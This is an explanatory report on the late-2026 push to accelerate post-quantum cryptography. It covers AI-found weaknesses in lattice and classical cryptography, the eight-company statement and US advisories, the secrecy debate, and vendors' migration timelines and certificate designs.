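The smallest version of ML-KEM has rank two and the largest has rank four, so the standards are on the safe side of that line. But the algorithm in the lattice papers also works at rank two and above. CIRG explains that for any fixed rank, the running time is quasi-polynomial as the blocks grow. This result is weaker than the one against ideal lattices and does not affect the sizes in use. Still, it is the kind of result Bernstein's argument would have led one to expect, and it gives anyone who treated rank two as a natural barrier reason to reconsider.

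CIRG mentions another recent result in a footnote, but only to distinguish it from Anthropic's. That result is a set of attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. The attacks build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Still, both results are theoretical advances against the same family of lattices, and both draw on work by AI companies.

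The software developer Andrew O'Shei published *Theoretical lattice speedups show why agility matters* on his own site on 1 December (O'Shei, 2026). He thinks engineers' decision to accept the pattern in structured lattices in exchange for speed and small keys will be harder to defend if AI models keep finding ways to exploit that pattern.

Ferry reads the same evidence more favourably. He welcomes the scrutiny because an unusually capable searcher has now examined the standards, and they still meet the security level that NIST set for them. His view has some merit, but an attack that nobody foresaw is also evidence that people's ability to foresee attacks is limited, and Anthropic became less confident in the long-term security of the two standards.

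The sceptics seem right that cryptographers understood these problems less well than they thought, but that alone does not mean companies should go back to the older methods. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses behind the US warning are in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that now protects the internet and "have always existed", so long use had not guaranteed that the older methods were sound. They also say NIST's post-quantum standards do not share those weaknesses.

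The doubts matter most where a company can't switch algorithms later. A web server that uses a hybrid can replace ML-KEM with an update. The risk of relying on lattices is much greater for a satellite or an industrial controller that will check software updates against one built-in ML-DSA key for twenty years, so SLH-DSA may well be the better choice there despite its larger signatures.

### What a hybrid costs

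The usual hybrid on the web is called X25519MLKEM768. It combines X25519, an elliptic-curve method, with the middle of ML-KEM's three sizes. The browser sends a 32-byte X25519 value and a 1,184-byte ML-KEM public key. The server replies with its own 32-byte value and a 1,088-byte ML-KEM message.

Cloudflare's *Prepping for post-quantum* puts the traffic at 2,272 bytes for ML-KEM and 64 for X25519, the elliptic-curve method. A company that has already decided to use ML-KEM therefore adds less than 3% to the size of these messages by keeping X25519 alongside it as a safeguard in case ML-KEM is broken.

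The total is also small for most websites. A million new connections would add about 2.3 gigabytes of data, roughly the size of one film. The burden is heavier for small devices. A sensor that opens a new connection for each 50-byte temperature reading would exchange about 45 times as much data for the ML-KEM step as for the reading.

The engineering is often a bigger problem than the extra data. Internet packets usually hold up to about 1,500 bytes, and a browser's opening message used to fit into one. With an ML-KEM key, the message often needs two packets, which some older equipment can't handle. Cloudflare lists these split messages among the problems engineers had to solve, along with reworking TLS and the certificate system around it. With a hybrid, engineers also have to maintain and test two methods, each of which can contain mistakes.

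The US warning changed what people wanted from hybrids. On 1 December the elliptic-curve half seemed to be the backup in case someone found a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, but from 2 December, with undisclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use, ML-KEM seemed more like the backup. A company that had installed a hybrid didn't have to guess which method would develop problems first.

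### Larger keys or a second family

CIRG had suggested higher security levels and more varied hybrids, but the security firms mostly left the choice of sizes and new algorithms to standards bodies. In those first days, none appears to have told customers to move to the largest version of ML-KEM or add a second post-quantum family alongside it. Latacora, writing after CIRG, still gave X25519MLKEM768 as the minimum to enable.

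There is a practical reason for this. A website can use only what its visitors' browsers offer, and the hybrid that the main browsers offer by default contains the middle size, so the owner of a public website can do little on their own to change it. A company has more freedom where it controls both ends, as on a link between two of its own data centres. There the largest version would use 3,136 bytes per key agreement instead of 2,272, a difference that would not noticeably affect most such links. Firms could have pointed this out with little trouble to anyone.

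A second family of algorithms is harder to recommend while HQC is unfinished. FrodoKEM would at least avoid the pattern that the new attack exploits, but its keys are large and common browsers do not offer it by default.

### Agility in practice

Nearly everyone who gave advice recommended crypto-agility. O'Shei contrasted it with "premature standard-picking", which is slightly misleading, since a company has to pick some standard to protect anything today. It can, however, avoid building the choice so deeply into a product that it can't be reversed.

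The work begins with an inventory, because a company can't replace cryptography that it doesn't know it has. Ferry advises listing each key's size as well as its algorithm, because size could matter if a future improvement to the attack affects some versions of ML-KEM before others. Compiling the inventory is a large job even for specialists. Cloudflare has worked on post-quantum cryptography for almost a decade, yet in September 2026 it was still building an AI tool, CryptoLabe, to find the cryptography in its own code and show what depends on it (*Using AI to chart a course for our post-quantum migration*, Cloudflare, 2026). It planned then to finish the migration by 2029, but moved the target to 2027 after the US warning (Cloudflare, 2026).

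Latacora suggests a smaller exercise that most companies could do in an afternoon. They would list every machine where a TLS connection ends and the data is decrypted, and write down how they would upgrade it and who can do so. An online shop might think it has one such machine and find several. The customer's browser connects to a delivery network such as Cloudflare's, which opens a second connection to the shop's own server. If only the first connection is post-quantum, an eavesdropper on the second can still record the data to decrypt later. Latacora also suggests checking whether outsiders can reach the shop's server directly, because a fix at the delivery network doesn't protect connections that bypass it.

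Next, the algorithm has to be a setting that staff can change without rewriting the software. For web traffic, this often means using a delivery network or similar managed service, whose operator can change the algorithm for all its customers at once. The shop can then switch faster, but it depends on the operator to decide when to change.

Staff also have to test the change. Connections may not use the hybrid even after it is turned on in a settings page, so Latacora tells companies to connect with a suitable browser or program and confirm which method the two sides choose. A cautious company would also remove a method on a test system to see what stops working. Otherwise it may find out during an emergency, when the mistakes that Ryan warned about are most likely.

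For signatures, a company has to retire the old key as well as add the new one. A device that trusts a new ML-DSA key but still trusts its old RSA key is no safer than before, because a forger can use whichever is weaker. Latacora advises starting with the devices that are hardest to update, since those will accept forged updates the longest.

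## The eight-company statement of 2 December

Late on Wednesday 2 December 2026, eight American technology companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle) jointly urged other organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) gives the full text, which is two sentences long. In the first, the companies "strongly support" US government guidance that urges organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. In the second, they say they are working to help organisations and governments make the change across the internet.

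The companies set no dates and gave no instructions. They addressed organisations, so individual users had nothing to act on. They also did not explain the urgency, and made no mention of AI, the undisclosed discoveries or the lattice papers.

The statement mattered mainly because of who signed it. Apple and Google make the operating systems on nearly all smartphones, several of the others run data centres that much of the economy relies on and rents, and Cloudflare handles traffic for millions of websites. These companies can move huge numbers of customers to a new method by changing a default setting, so their promise to help matters more than their endorsement. Some of them also have a financial interest in the migration, since they sell services to companies that would rather not do it themselves.

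"As soon as possible" presumably meant sooner than the existing target. Officials in the US and elsewhere had wanted to finish upgrading by 2031, according to Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, quoted in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). He added that usable quantum computers could arrive before then.

### Whether SpaceX signed

Reports differ on whether eight or nine companies signed the statement. *Cloudflare CEO Issues Urgent Warning Over Internet Encryption* (Robinson), a short Newsweek item marked as a developing story, lists SpaceX as a ninth signatory. *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning* (Eddy, 2026) also counted nine companies on 4 December. Newsweek's other report, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto), gives eight, as does *Tech Giants Back Push To ‘Accelerate’ Post-Quantum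 Encryption Shift* (Alspach, 2026).

The companies' own copies support the lower number. Anthropic's page and OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* have the same text and the same eight names, without SpaceX. Anthropic last edited its page at 10.17 pm US Eastern time on 2 December, so SpaceX could in principle have signed later without the page being updated. Robinson also quotes the statement with a capital letter in "Internet", which neither copy has, a small sign that she was working from a different version. Another signatory may have added SpaceX to its own copy, but unless such a copy turns up, eight is the right count.

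### What the US government had said that day

The government had published two documents a few hours earlier. The NSA addressed the more urgent one to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which hold classified information or serve the military, and told them to accelerate their migration immediately. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) relays the agency's argument that delay exposes sensitive information, raises costs and disrupts critical systems.

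Part of the hurry came from an existing timetable. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) points out that these systems already faced a 1 January deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's set of approved algorithms. The agency also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government has not approved for its own use. Some of these are widely used to secure websites, according to Matishak and Martin. The NSA has long approved a narrower range of methods than commercial companies use, so a method's absence from its list is not in itself evidence of a new weakness.

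But the NSA also gave a new reason, that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. It called this, together with the older worry about quantum computers, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Edoardo Persichetti, who has done research in mathematical cryptography at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that a warning like this from the NSA was "quite rare" and had surprised him.

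The eight companies linked to the second document, which was calmer in tone. The NSA issued it jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The three bodies wrote that the newest AI models had solved previously unsolved mathematical problems, and that this ability has real implications for cryptography. They repeated that American companies had disclosed discoveries about cryptography in use. In consultation with those companies, they judged that, for now, recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

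That phrase does not rule out an attack that only a few governments could afford, which would not be widespread, or one that needed several more years of work, which would not be immediate. The assessment was not fully independent, because the companies that made the discoveries took part in it. But those companies knew the findings best, and they would have had little to gain from playing down a danger that might become obvious within weeks.

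President Trump had already signed Executive Order 14412 in June 2026 to speed up the government's preparation for post-quantum cryptography. In the joint document, the three bodies describe a wider effort to bring together AI developers, cloud providers, chip makers and operators of critical infrastructure. Sabin and Olson (2026) report in *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* that the companies' statement followed private briefings on the discoveries. The statement was therefore probably part of a coordinated announcement, which would explain how eight companies that often compete agreed on a text within hours.

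### Matthew Prince's warning

Cloudflare's chief executive was much blunter than the statement his company had signed. "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it," Prince wrote on X the same day. He confirmed that Cloudflare had received a briefing and suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum".

Another user asked which systems could be at risk, and Prince told him to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*). That covers nearly all classical public-key cryptography. Prince was offering a safe assumption for planning, not claiming that attackers can break both methods. His answer also gave little help to anyone deciding what to fix first.

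Some people on X objected that the government had just denied any immediate and widespread threat. The two messages are easier to reconcile given how long a migration takes. Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace its key agreement, and its records must stay secret for ten. A record it sends just before it finishes, in December 2029, must stay secret until December 2039. An attack that became practical in 2035 is hardly an immediate threat in 2026, but it would expose every record that someone had copied in the meantime. The hospital should therefore start the replacement in 2026, even if nobody can attack it yet.

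Other experts took roughly this view, but more calmly. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the migration as a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. They may not have known what Prince had learned in his briefing, so their calm and his alarm may have been based on different information.

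### The link to Claude's lattice finding

The lattice papers had been in the news for two days, and many journalists treated the warning as the next stage of the same story. Sabin and Olson called the warning a sharp escalation from Monday, when Anthropic had disclosed a theoretical attack on next-generation encryption. A report carried by ABC News described the lattice finding as background to the warning. Neither claimed that the finding had caused the warning, but a reader could easily have assumed it had.

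Chowdhary (2026) did make the causal claim in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*. Anthropic had shown the US government drafts of the lattice papers before publication, and Chowdhary wrote that this "fed into" Wednesday's advisory. gHale made a different mistake, opening by announcing that quantum computing had arrived and giving that as the reason for the NSA's advice. The NSA had cited discoveries by AI companies alongside existing concerns about quantum computers.

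The government's wording left it unclear whether it was referring to the lattice papers. The phrase "some cryptography currently in use" could have included ML-KEM, which is used on a large share of web connections. But there were two reasons to doubt the link. The government said that *companies* had disclosed discoveries, whereas the lattice papers came from Anthropic alone. The stronger reason was that it told everyone to adopt the standards those papers were about, which would have been strange advice if those standards were the ones affected. By 4 December Soghoian was telling readers to treat the government's statement and the lattice papers as separate.

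On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, which was referring to them in its 2 December announcement. The companies confirmed that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They added that there was no immediate threat to the public.

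Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed that the lattice work and the undisclosed discoveries are separate, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This gives the claim a second government's backing, but nothing public shows whether the agency examined the discoveries itself or relied on what the Americans told it.

Outsiders can't check the claim that the new standards are unaffected, because they can't see the weaknesses. The best public evidence for it is that the NSA is pushing the networks that carry America's own secrets towards those standards. Many cryptographers distrust the agency, and it might have reasons to recommend weak encryption to others, but it has no obvious reason to protect those networks with standards it knows to be affected.

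### Recommending lattices two days after the papers

The separation makes the companies' advice easier to understand, but some tension remains. On Monday Anthropic had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and on Wednesday it joined seven other companies in urging everyone to adopt standards built mainly on them.

This is not a contradiction, because the companies recommended lattices as better than the cryptography they would replace, without claiming that lattices are certain to last. The cryptographers' review group had already made that comparison for quantum attacks, and the government's warning added to the case against some of the cryptography in use. Confidence in the new standards could fall a good deal and still be higher than confidence in the old ones.

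Chowdhary reports that on Monday Anthropic told organisations to keep migrating, with hybrids and agile systems. It did not advise against the standards. Cloudflare was also consistent. It reassured its customers on 30 November, then brought its own migration forward after the US warning, which it is unlikely to have done if the lattice papers had worried its engineers.

A harder objection is that AI models had found weaknesses in both kinds of mathematics within a few months, so they might soon find another. Persichetti told Paoletto that cryptographers usually judge a system by the best known attack, and that AI might quickly find an improvement that would have taken people years. That applies to lattices as much as to anything else. It is a reason to avoid depending on one method, but not a reason to stay with RSA, since AI can search for attacks on RSA too.

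The two-sentence statement is weakest here because the companies told organisations to move quickly but omitted the advice about hybrids and agility that Anthropic had given on Monday. A company that took the statement literally could have replaced its elliptic-curve key agreement with ML-KEM alone, fixed in hardware, and would be in serious trouble if someone later found a practical attack on ML-KEM. One more sentence recommending hybrids would have removed most of the apparent contradiction.

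NIST's statement of 3 December raises a similar question, because it expressed confidence in the new standards but also called for haste. Soghoian points out that the statement of confidence refers to the research Anthropic had reported, which appears to mean the lattice papers. The call for haste concerns the older methods. NIST said it was assessing whether its current quantum-vulnerable standards were still adequate, and that it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable for withdrawing them. The two positions are compatible, but NIST did not say whether the undisclosed discoveries had prompted the reassessment.

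### The dispute over secrecy

Neither the government nor the eight companies named the affected systems. Soghoian, who writes about privacy and security, made the fullest complaint about this. NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, had published only one short statement, which named no algorithms and was not linked from its home page or news pages. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent about the discoveries. As Soghoian understands it, those who knew the details had agreed to keep them secret and would lose access to the most important event of their careers if they spoke. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which much of the field regards as hostile.

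The public therefore had only partial information. Some people searched the NSA's guidance for clues, others repeated what unnamed sources had told them, and anyone who knew the answer was not supposed to correct their mistakes.

For a company, the more practical problem is deciding what to fix first. A manufacturer might have a website, a private network that links its factories and a signing key for the software in its machines. All of them use classical public-key cryptography, and its engineers can work on only one at a time. To choose, they would want to know which methods have a weakness, what resources an attack would require and whether it threatens signatures, key agreement or both. On 2 December they would have learned only that some cryptography was affected and that they should hurry. They could still have followed general rules, such as starting with data that must stay secret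 for a long time, but those rules were already available a year earlier.

Soghoian worries most that alarm might lead organisations to rush the migration. He compares it to the work before the year 2000, when companies repaired software that stored years as two digits, but this time they would not have years to plan and test. A rushed replacement costs more and can bring down the systems it is meant to protect. He cites a recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the disruption that network changes can cause. The risk is real, but organisations had known for years that they would have to migrate, and those that started early had less left to do.

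Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, and kept them secret to read other people's messages, earlier disclosure would have allowed a slower and cheaper migration. He acknowledges that nobody without access to classified information can answer this, and no public evidence shows that the agency knew. The US government uses a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal security flaws that it finds. Soghoian considers it tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it even covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. His argument doesn't depend on what the NSA knew. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in decisions about keeping such weaknesses secret, because those decisions affect every bank and hospital.

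The argument for withholding the details is that migration takes years, so attackers could use a published working method long before most organisations had replaced the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

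They defend the research by arguing that early discovery gives defenders time. They cite the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things, and they note that there are laboratories outside the United States. Another laboratory might therefore find the weaknesses independently, which is a good reason to migrate quickly but also limits what secrecy can achieve. The method could also be stolen, since Sabin and Olson observe that any such algorithm immediately becomes a prime target for foreign spies. Withholding it gives defenders more time, but how much is not publicly known.

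Soghoian, however, was asking for less than the method. His main complaint was that NIST would not say which standards have a problem. Naming them would let companies prioritize their work, but it would also tell attackers where to look. The government had already revealed something useful by announcing that weaknesses exist, because people search harder when they know there is something to find. How much more a name would help attackers depends on the weakness, and the people who know enough to judge that have agreed not to discuss it.

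The same defence does not cover everything the companies left out on 2 December. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the discoveries were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. An attacker could have guessed this from the advice to adopt those standards. If the eight companies had said so in their statement, a manager wondering whether to keep installing ML-KEM would have had an answer that evening.

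## Companies that brought their own deadlines forward

By 5 December, at least four of the eight companies that had urged others to hurry had also changed their own plans. Cloudflare moved the end of its migration from 2029 to 2027. Google announced stricter rules for the certificates its Chrome browser accepts, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to migrate their own systems within seven months. Cloudflare's promise is the easiest to assess because it had published a detailed roadmap in the spring.

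### Cloudflare's two roadmaps

In April, Cloudflare (2026) set out four milestones, ending with full post-quantum security in 2029. On 3 December, the day after the US warning, it announced a faster plan called Project Quantum Leap. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) gives the new dates, with the final deadline at the end of 2027. Deutscher's *Tech giants, AI labs back push to accelerate post-quantum cryptography adoption* (2026) gives the same final deadline.

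| What becomes post-quantum | Plan of April 2026 | Plan of 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures between Cloudflare and customers' own servers | Mid-2026 | Already available |
| Signatures between visitors and Cloudflare | Mid-2027 | Ready to issue certificates by the end of March 2027 |
| Signatures in Cloudflare One, its service for company networks | Early 2028 | End of 2027, with everything else |
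| All products and internal systems | 2029 | End of 2027 |

The March date for certificates predates the alarm. On 30 September, Zorz (2026) reported in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare would start issuing them in the first quarter of 2027, which ends on the same day as the deadline announced in December. After the US warning, the company brought the rest of the work forward by one to two years, depending on when in 2029 it had expected to finish.

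Cloudflare's reasons also changed. In April, they were advances in quantum computing. Google had greatly improved the quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic curves, and had published a proof that it had the algorithm without revealing the algorithm itself. The same day, a group called Oratomic published an estimate that breaking P-256 would take 10,000 qubits. Some types of quantum computer need about a thousand error-prone qubits to make one reliable qubit, but Oratomic's design needs only three or four. Cloudflare concluded from Google's priorities that Google thought a capable machine might exist as early as 2030.

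In December, Cloudflare said that "AI-accelerated research" had made its move to post-quantum security more urgent. El Folio's *Cloudflare adelanta a 2027 toda su seguridad poscuántica* (2026) also cites the US warnings and the need to strengthen both encryption and identity checks. Cloudflare's phrase could include the lattice papers, but the undisclosed discoveries are the better reason for haste. Cloudflare had received a briefing on them, so it may have known more than it could publish.

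### How much work remained

The new date will be hard to meet. In April, Cloudflare wrote that replacing signatures would take "years, not months", and in December it gave itself thirteen months to finish. After adding the new signatures, the company has to stop its systems from accepting the old ones, then replace every password and access token that passed through the old connections, in case someone has stolen them. GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare will also require critical vendors to protect its data with post-quantum cryptography, but a vendor may need longer than Cloudflare does.

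While its target was still 2029, Cloudflare listed the status of eight kinds of connection in its public documentation. Post-quantum key agreement worked on seven of them and on most of the eighth, the company's internal network. Post-quantum signatures worked on just one, the connection to customers' own servers.

Valenta and Guthrie's *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* describes how Cloudflare had to install a software update that it had put off for four years. The update also enforced a rule about certificates that the old version had ignored. Engineers tested it for weeks and released it slowly, but on 10 June it still rejected a small number of customers' certificates, and Cloudflare had to withdraw it and add an exception. A faster timetable leaves less time for such testing, which missed this problem even after weeks of work.

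To use the new signatures, customers also have to create suitable certificates, upload them to Cloudflare and install them on their websites' servers. The milestone Cloudflare reached in mid-2026 therefore gave customers the option of using the signatures, but it is little evidence of how many do.

### What the 73% counts

Cloudflare's best-known figure is that 73% of human traffic to its network uses post-quantum encryption, up from just over 65% in April. *Cloudflare 计划 2027 年全面转向后量子加密* (杨, 2026) dates the 73% figure to 1 December, the day before the US warning, so it doesn't reflect any response to the warning.

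Cloudflare Radar pages such as *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466* report adoption as a share of web requests, so someone who loads hundreds of pages a day counts for much more than someone who loads three. The 73% figure is therefore not the share of people or websites with post-quantum protection.

It also covers only key agreement. In all of those connections, GeekRadar points out, the website still proves its identity with a classical certificate.

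The figure also leaves out the second connection, from Cloudflare to the website's server. Cloudflare has supported post-quantum key agreement there since 2023, but the website's server must support it too. If an online pharmacy's server doesn't, the name of the medicine a patient orders travels over that connection with only classical key agreement, even though the patient's visit may still count toward the 73%.

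### Why post-quantum certificates are large

In June 2026 Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that signs websites' certificates, explained why certificate authorities like itself could not simply switch to ML-DSA. A browser that opens a website today typically receives five signatures and two public keys.

An authority uses its root key, which browsers already know, to sign the certificate of an intermediate key, and uses the intermediate key to sign websites' certificates. The browser therefore checks two signatures to get from the website to a root it trusts. Another two usually come from public logs of certificates, which let website owners notice if someone has obtained a false certificate for their site. The server makes the fifth during the connection, to prove that it holds the private key matching its certificate. The two public keys are the website's and the intermediate one.

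With the common elliptic-curve method, signatures and public keys take 64 bytes each, so five signatures and two keys total 448 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature takes 2,420 bytes and a public key 1,312. The same five signatures and two keys then total 14,724 bytes, about 33 times as much and enough to fill ten internet packets. ML-KEM adds only 2,272 bytes to a connection, which is one reason key agreement could change first.

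The ten packets have to arrive before the page can start to load. Let's Encrypt cites Cloudflare's finding that, at this size, a meaningful share of connections fail and the rest become slower.

Cloudflare could use ordinary ML-DSA certificates for the connections to customers' servers because it controls one end of them. It keeps each connection open and sends many visitors' requests through it, whereas a browser visiting a new website has no open connection to reuse. The customer can also set up a private certificate authority just for these connections, with no intermediate key and no public logs. That leaves two signatures and one key, or 6,152 bytes. If a connection carries a thousand requests, that averages about six bytes per request.

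### How Merkle Tree Certificates shrink them

Merkle Tree Certificates are a new kind of website certificate that Cloudflare, Google and others are developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An authority signs a whole batch of certificates at once instead of signing each one separately.

Suppose the batch contains records for four websites, A, B, C and D. Each record links a website's name to its public key. The authority computes a fingerprint of each record, a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the record. It combines the fingerprints of A and B into a new fingerprint, does the same for C and D, and then combines the two results into one top fingerprint. The authority and another trusted party sign only the top fingerprint. Browsers download the signed top fingerprints in the background, before they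 need them.

When a browser visits A, the certificate gives it A's record, B's fingerprint and the combined fingerprint of C and D. The browser computes A's fingerprint, combines it with B's and then with the C and D fingerprint, and compares the result with the top fingerprint it already has. If they match, A's record was in the signed batch. A forger who put a different key in the record would get a different top fingerprint.

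The proof stays short because each doubling of the batch adds only one fingerprint. For a batch of about a million websites, the proof contains twenty fingerprints, or 640 bytes at the common size of 32 bytes each.

The server still has to sign during the connection, since anyone can copy a certificate, and the browser still needs the server's public key. With ML-DSA-44 and a batch of a million websites, the total is 4,372 bytes, less than a third of the 14,724 bytes that five signatures and two keys would take. Let's Encrypt says the result is even smaller than what websites send today, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The remaining ML-DSA signature and key take 3,732 bytes, while all five signatures and both keys take only 1,792 bytes with RSA-2048, the larger of today's common methods. Let's Encrypt may be counting other contents of today's certificates.

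The saving also depends on the browser having a recent top fingerprint. A laptop that has been switched off for three months won't have one, so the server has to send a longer certificate that includes the large signatures. The laptop can still connect, but more slowly.

The design also prevents anyone from issuing a certificate in secret, a benefit unrelated to quantum computers. Authorities currently issue a certificate and report it to the public logs in separate steps, but a Merkle Tree Certificate can't exist outside a published batch.

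### Being ready to issue certificates

Cloudflare plans to issue its first Merkle Tree Certificates early in 2027, free of charge. But a browser accepts a certificate only if the browser's maker trusts the authority that issued it, and Cloudflare was not yet a public certificate authority when it announced its plans in September. Zorz reported then that Cloudflare's applications to Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were pending. Cloudflare had also agreed to buy root keys from GlobalSign, an established authority, so that older phones that no longer receive updates would recognise its ordinary certificates.

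The new certificates need separate approval under Chrome's post-quantum programme. Cloudflare could therefore be ready to issue them by its March deadline while no ordinary visitor's browser yet accepts them.

Google seems to have brought its timetable forward too, and that timetable matters at least as much as Cloudflare's. In March 2026, DigiCert (2026), another certificate authority, described Google's plan to have a new list of trusted post-quantum authorities by late 2027. Encryption Consulting put the process for admitting authorities at around the third quarter of that year. In Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, the Chrome team said it was working with authorities to make the certificates available "very early next year". That could be half a year or more sooner, although these dates may not refer to the same step. The team added that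 most other major browsers had announced support, but this doesn't mean that people already have it on their devices.

Wide use will also depend on other certificate authorities, such as Let's Encrypt, which secures more than 500 million websites, according to Encryption Consulting. As of June, Let's Encrypt planned to have a test system in late 2026 and be ready for real use in 2027.

Old browsers will be a problem for much longer. A website that blocks them would lose visitors, so it has to keep a classical certificate as well, which a forger could then imitate even to visitors whose browsers accept both kinds. Cloudflare acknowledged in April that the web as a whole can't simply switch off the old certificates. One remedy it mentioned, "PQ HSTS", would protect an up-to-date browser from being downgraded to a classical certificate, but wouldn't help a browser that supports only classical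 ones. Cloudflare's end-of-2027 goal covers its own products and infrastructure, so the company could reach it while many visitors still rely on classical certificates.

### Google's dates

The firmest date in Google's announcement concerns older cryptography. On 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting public authorities' certificates that use a key on the P-256 elliptic curve. Visitors to a site that still uses one will see a full-page warning.

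Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted about one in four current web certificates as affected. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, so most websites will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without their owners noticing. The certificate authorities have much more to do, some of it before Christmas. Chrome will check the authority's keys but not the website's own key. That key can stay on P-256 for now, though Google encourages owners to change it too.

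This change drops P-256 sooner than governments had asked. According to Let's Encrypt, NIST's draft guidance would have discouraged its use after 2030 and forbidden it after 2035. But the change does not make any certificate post-quantum. Hurst notes that the replacements will come from authorities that use RSA or P-384, a larger elliptic curve, and a large enough quantum computer would break both. Martin (2026) reports in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* that Google did not explain why it singled out P-256 and cited only the NSA's call for urgency. The decision has fed the rumours about the undisclosed discoveries but doesn't confirm any of them.

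Google had set a company-wide deadline of 2029 on 25 March 2026, which Cloudflare then matched, according to *Cloudflare Joins Google* (2026). In August, Google Cloud published a more detailed schedule. Mascellino (2026), in *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone*, reported that it aimed to address the risk of "harvest now, decrypt later" by 2027 and to pursue its wider goals through 2028.

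Both dates came before the lattice papers and the US warning. On 3 December, Adkins (2026) wrote on Google's behalf in *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* that the company had championed the transition since 2015 and had already accelerated it. Google clearly made changes to Chrome that week, but it is uncertain whether it also moved its company-wide deadline.

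### Anthropic, OpenAI and the other signatories

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were "aggressively" bringing forward the migration of their own systems to the first half of 2027. They had previously expected to finish "several years out", but did not give an exact date for the old plan. Critical systems will be ready earlier, but the companies did not say which ones or how much earlier.

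The two companies' deadline is the shortest that any of the eight has announced for all of its own systems. It also suggests that they don't think the danger is many years away, since they would have little reason to disrupt their own work if it were. Their view carries some weight because they found the undisclosed weaknesses and know more about them than almost anyone else. But they had also just told everyone else to hurry, and would have looked foolish if they had kept to a plan that took several years.

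The promise is also harder to check than Cloudflare's, because Anthropic and OpenAI published no milestones and did not define "finished". Finished could mean that every system supports the new methods, or that every system has also stopped accepting the old ones, which takes much longer. Neither company mentioned suppliers, though both run their models partly in other companies' data centres, so some of the work may be outside their control.

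Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Oracle also signed the joint statement of 2 December, but its text, which Alspach reproduces, does not commit them to a deadline for their own migration. That omission affects many customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A hospital that keeps its records on rented servers can replace the cryptography in its own software, but it also needs to know when its provider will replace the parts the hospital can't change.

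## Phone and laptop protections that were already post-quantum

On 30 November, hours before the lattice papers appeared, the news site Implicator published *What to Do If AI Breaks Your Encryption*, a guide for ordinary users. It sorted everyday protections into those that vendors had already updated and those still waiting for an update. The first group included browsers, Apple devices, iMessage and the messaging app Signal.

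The vendors' documentation supports that grouping, but the upgrades cover only key agreement. Websites and iMessage senders still prove their identity with classical signatures.

| Product | Default since | Methods combined | What the other side needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Edge on computers | Version 131 | X25519 and ML-KEM-768 | A server that supports the hybrid |
| Firefox | Version 132 on computers, 145 on Android | X25519 and ML-KEM-768 | The same |
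| Safari and many Apple apps | iOS 26, macOS 26 and related systems | X25519 and ML-KEM-768 | The same |
| iMessage | iOS 17.4, macOS 14.4, watchOS 10.4 | P-256 and Kyber | Devices with those versions or later |
| Signal | 2023 for the start of a chat, October 2025 for later keys | Elliptic curves and a lattice method | An up-to-date Signal app |

Kyber is the method that NIST turned into ML-KEM, and the number after ML-KEM or Kyber gives the size. ML-KEM-768 is the middle one.

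### Browsers

Users of current browsers don't have to switch anything on. Cloudflare's *PQC support* also lists Brave, Opera and Tor Browser as using the hybrid by default.

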